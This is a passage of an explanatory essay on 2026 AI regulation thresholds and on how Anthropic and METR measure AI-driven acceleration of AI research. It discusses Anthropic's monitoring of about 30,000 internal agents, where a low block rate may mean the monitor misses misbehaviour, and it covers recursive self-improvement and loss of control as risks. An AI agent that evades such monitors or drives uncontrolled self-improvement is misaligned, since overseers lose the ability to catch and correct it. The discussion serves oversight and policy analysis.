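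### Counting money as well

Another way to decide whom to regulate is by a company's revenue or spending. Anthropic suggested this in 2025, when it was asking only for transparency rules. *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* gave example cut-offs of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Revenue is easy to audit, and a company can't reduce it with a better algorithm. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and a company may earn very little until after it has finished its most dangerous model.

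In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial tests mostly determine which developers the rules cover. By Clark's figures, training a model with 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million, which a company at the spending limit spends in about four days. The compute test mainly excludes large companies that sell products built on other firms' models. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and said a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

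The covered companies would have to test their models for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator publish a review of it. These requirements go well beyond the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed them. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software flaws, had settled the matter, and he compared the rules he now wanted to aircraft testing.

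The framework also calls for some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, a stronger power than Clark was comfortable with when he warned against licensing in 2024. Under one of several options Anthropic offered, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own judgement of the danger. That would limit the abuse of power, but it would also make the government depend on evaluators in a field that Anthropic describes as immature. Ideally, the company would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluations.

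In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected instead that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. Under the June framework, a startup would be exempt until it also met one of the financial tests. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

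### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. That version places some duties on every developer above 10^26 operations of training compute and more on larger companies. The table compares its tiers with the other rules.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Size of company | Main duties |
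|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No test | Assess and reduce risks, test models, report incidents |
| SB 53, all frontier developers | 10^26 | No test | Publish model reports, report incidents |
| SB 53, large developers | 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue | Also publish a safety framework |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | Over $500 million annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion annual AI research spending | Test for four risks, publish risk reports, hire an independent evaluator |
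| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | 10^26 | No test | Publish model reports, report incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI development spending | Also publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | 10^26 | Over three years, more than $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI development spending | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

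The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would cover some companies too small for Anthropic's framework, but a company would have to meet tests for both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would avoid the safety framework and the audit. Anthropic's framework would cover it, since spending alone is enough. The July bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26 total, which partly answers the objection about reasoning models.

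The bill handles improvements in algorithms badly. The official in charge would have to review the compute thresholds at least every two years and consider advances in algorithms, but could only raise the thresholds. If dangerous models came to need less compute, lowering the thresholds would take a new law. The bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own rules of this kind, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would survive, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

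Two proposals from the past few weeks would impose heavier requirements on the companies they cover. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff presents the bill as aimed at the most advanced AI development. The bipartisan SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft for frontier models, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A mistake about coverage would do more harm under either proposal than under a disclosure law, because a company wrongly included could have to wait for permission to sell its product, and a dangerous model wrongly left out would escape the strongest checks.

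The SAFE AI Act could also turn compute thresholds, which now mostly determine who must file reports, into caps on what a company may build. The government's AI testing centre could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, and compute is the most obvious input to limit. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. If training compute keeps growing at the current rate reported by Epoch AI, the largest training runs would by then be about 11 times as large as when the law passed.

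## Publishing measurements from inside AI companies

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know how many operations the developer used to train a model. The regulator can't tell from that number how the developer does its research, and by 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of that research. If AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more, capabilities could improve faster than governments can respond. In the extreme case, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own successor without human help.

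Outsiders can see very little of this, and almost all the evidence on it comes from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* put it. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to manage with roughly the access an ordinary customer has, but customers see only the finished model.

Public tests hard enough to measure finished models were also running out. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that it was at least 16 hours, because it had too few longer tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant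 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic had already faced this problem in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

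The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so people who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as people who put it at 49 percent. Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

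The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and one table included questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR would have been sceptical of even a better survey, because its earlier experiments had found that software developers are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

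METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. This included its own tests and the lack of any credible account, after months of public use, of the model automating a scientific field. METR also thought Anthropic was asking too narrow a question, because AI that carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without replacing every researcher. It recommended tracking earlier signs, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

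### What the Anthropic Institute published

METR (2026) posted the review on 8 May, a day after Clark's Anthropic Institute published a research agenda that included a similar idea. Under the heading "Telemetry for AI R&D", Anthropic (2026) asked how to measure the overall speed of AI research, what technical systems this would require, and whether the readings could give early warning of recursive self-improvement. It also asked where people could step in to slow an "intelligence explosion", and whether governments or companies should have that power.

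Clark had reason to hurry, since he put the odds of fully autonomous AI self-improvement before the end of 2028 at around 60 percent. According to a reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, he had also told the podcaster Ezra Klein that one of his priorities for the year was better data on the acceleration of research inside Anthropic.

Anthropic published some of that data in June in *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Clark. As of May, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Favaro and Clark said almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Favaro and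 Clark thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is more useful because it is monitoring in Clark's sense. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The comparison between models is fair, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would speed up 52-fold.

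Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models for a better next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Researchers at Anthropic evidently still had better judgement than the models, at least at their best.

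Favaro and Clark also wanted the world to have a way to slow or pause frontier AI development. They expected Anthropic to join in if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Two years earlier, Clark had been arguing against people who wanted to halt development. He still had not joined them, because he and Favaro thought that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers used it to catch up. Clark had previously wanted measurement to help governments make better policy, but now rival companies would also need it to check that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark admitted that this would be difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

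### How much of the research Claude leads

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Five days later the Institute published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which presents three measurements that other companies could copy. According to Park's (2026) detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Favaro and Phillie Wright wrote the paper and Clark set the direction of the research. Anthropic cautioned that it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated on a slowdown.

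The first measurement, the R&D Automation Index, estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, people and AI collaborate, and at AL4, AI leads, doing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the levels. By August, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was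 at AL5.

Since Claude is grading Claude, a systematic error in its judgement could affect the whole index. Park notes that an outside check would need a method shared between companies, and a third party or another company's model to test Claude's grading. The sample could also miss work that nobody writes down.

Even a perfect index would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose the 26 percent were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before. Research would then go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be much larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because some of what Claude does is work people would otherwise have skipped. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of software errors, a job the engineer in charge thought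 would have taken a person four years. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work done by AI a fairly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does.

### How well Anthropic watches its agents

An AI agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, such as running code or giving work to other agents. In August, about 30,000 of them were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform alone. The second measurement covers the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, how quickly reviews happen, and how often the system blocks an action or sends it for review.

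Anthropic reported that its monitoring covered 100 percent of agent actions. One system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August, it blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reads records of what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 a week for closer examination. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority (about one in 2,000).

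A block rate of 0.002 percent is not clearly good news, because a monitor blocks very little both when agents behave well and when it fails to recognise bad behaviour. Full coverage doesn't resolve this, since a monitor can examine an action and wrongly approve it. Park explains that to tell these cases apart, a company would have to publish how often its monitors catch known examples of misbehaviour and let independent testers try to get past them.

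### Where the computing power goes

The third measurement is compute allocation, the division of a company's computing power among different kinds of work. Anthropic examined the week from 13 to 20 July and found that safety research received 6 percent of the compute used for all AI research and development, and 12 percent of the compute used for the AI-led part of it.

Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so 6 percent of the compute could involve a far larger share of the company's researchers and attention. A single week may also be unrepresentative, since starting or finishing a large training run changes every percentage. To check the figures, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic defined safety research and classify a random sample of the work themselves.

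Anthropic nevertheless called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Compute is hard to fake, as Heim argued about thresholds. Data centres can record how long each chip runs, and an inspector can compare a company's reported total with its chips and bills, but nobody can count good research ideas this way.

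But this works much better for checking how much computing power a company uses in total than for checking how it divides that power between safety and capabilities research. A chip performs the same kinds of arithmetic whether a researcher is trying to make a model safer or more capable. To tell which, the inspector has to look at the code, the data and the purpose of the experiment.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, tried to solve this problem in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they proposed that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, who ran the job and, for research, the code and data involved. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate work that improves capabilities from work that doesn't.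 Research that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, so that a company could not avoid a limit by relabeling its research.

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would verify them. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company with no limits puts 66 percent of its compute into capabilities. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20 percent, and more than half of the compute goes to serving customers. The company would keep its chips and could earn money from them, which may make the proposal easier to accept than a ban on large training runs.

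Dean and Larsen don't trust companies to report these numbers on their own. Executives could lie, or employees could run secret projects that the leadership doesn't know about. A company could also meet its target without lying outright, by using computers outside the reported total or by classifying doubtful projects generously. Dean and Larsen want companies to report first through the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and then through a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. The liability might also make chief executives and boards check their own figures more carefully.

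They consider even this basic system, with its auditor, too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even then. An error of that size wouldn't hide a cut from 66 percent to 20, but it could easily hide a change in a small category, such as the 4 percent that their example company devotes to research that doesn't improve capabilities.

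### METR's estimate of the speed-up

None of the three September measurements shows how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR staff studied that question from 12 August to 29 October by examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

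The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. That figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work.

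METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each originally supplied half, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine (3²) times the labour. Cotra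 estimates a multiple of four to nine at the start, rising to perhaps ten today because researchers find the easiest ideas first. This is close to the roughly 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff now informally report.

Anthropic had earlier assumed a much weaker connection between productivity and progress. It had estimated that doubling progress this way would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing, or about 40-fold if staff were right about their fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the requirement at around fivefold and called for more credible measurements. Whether the survey answer was reassuring or alarming therefore depended on an assumption that nobody had tested well.

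### Can a company measure itself?

Anthropic chose the three measurements, wrote the definitions and decided what to publish. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress that would worry a regulator. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company had been speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

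Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives a specific reason for suspicion. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. There, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

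The difference is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

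To address the conflict of interest, Anthropic promised in September to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. In October it announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. This was an improvement on the spring, when it could have stopped METR from publishing its review. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see.

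The power to redact mattered in the November assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since an account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same, which would undermine a slowdown. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Lorica observed that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

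Another check is for competitors to publish the same measurement. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, the prediction error of a model after its first stage of training, going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, still considers loss an excellent research tool but is more doubtful about using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company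 could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better at AI research.
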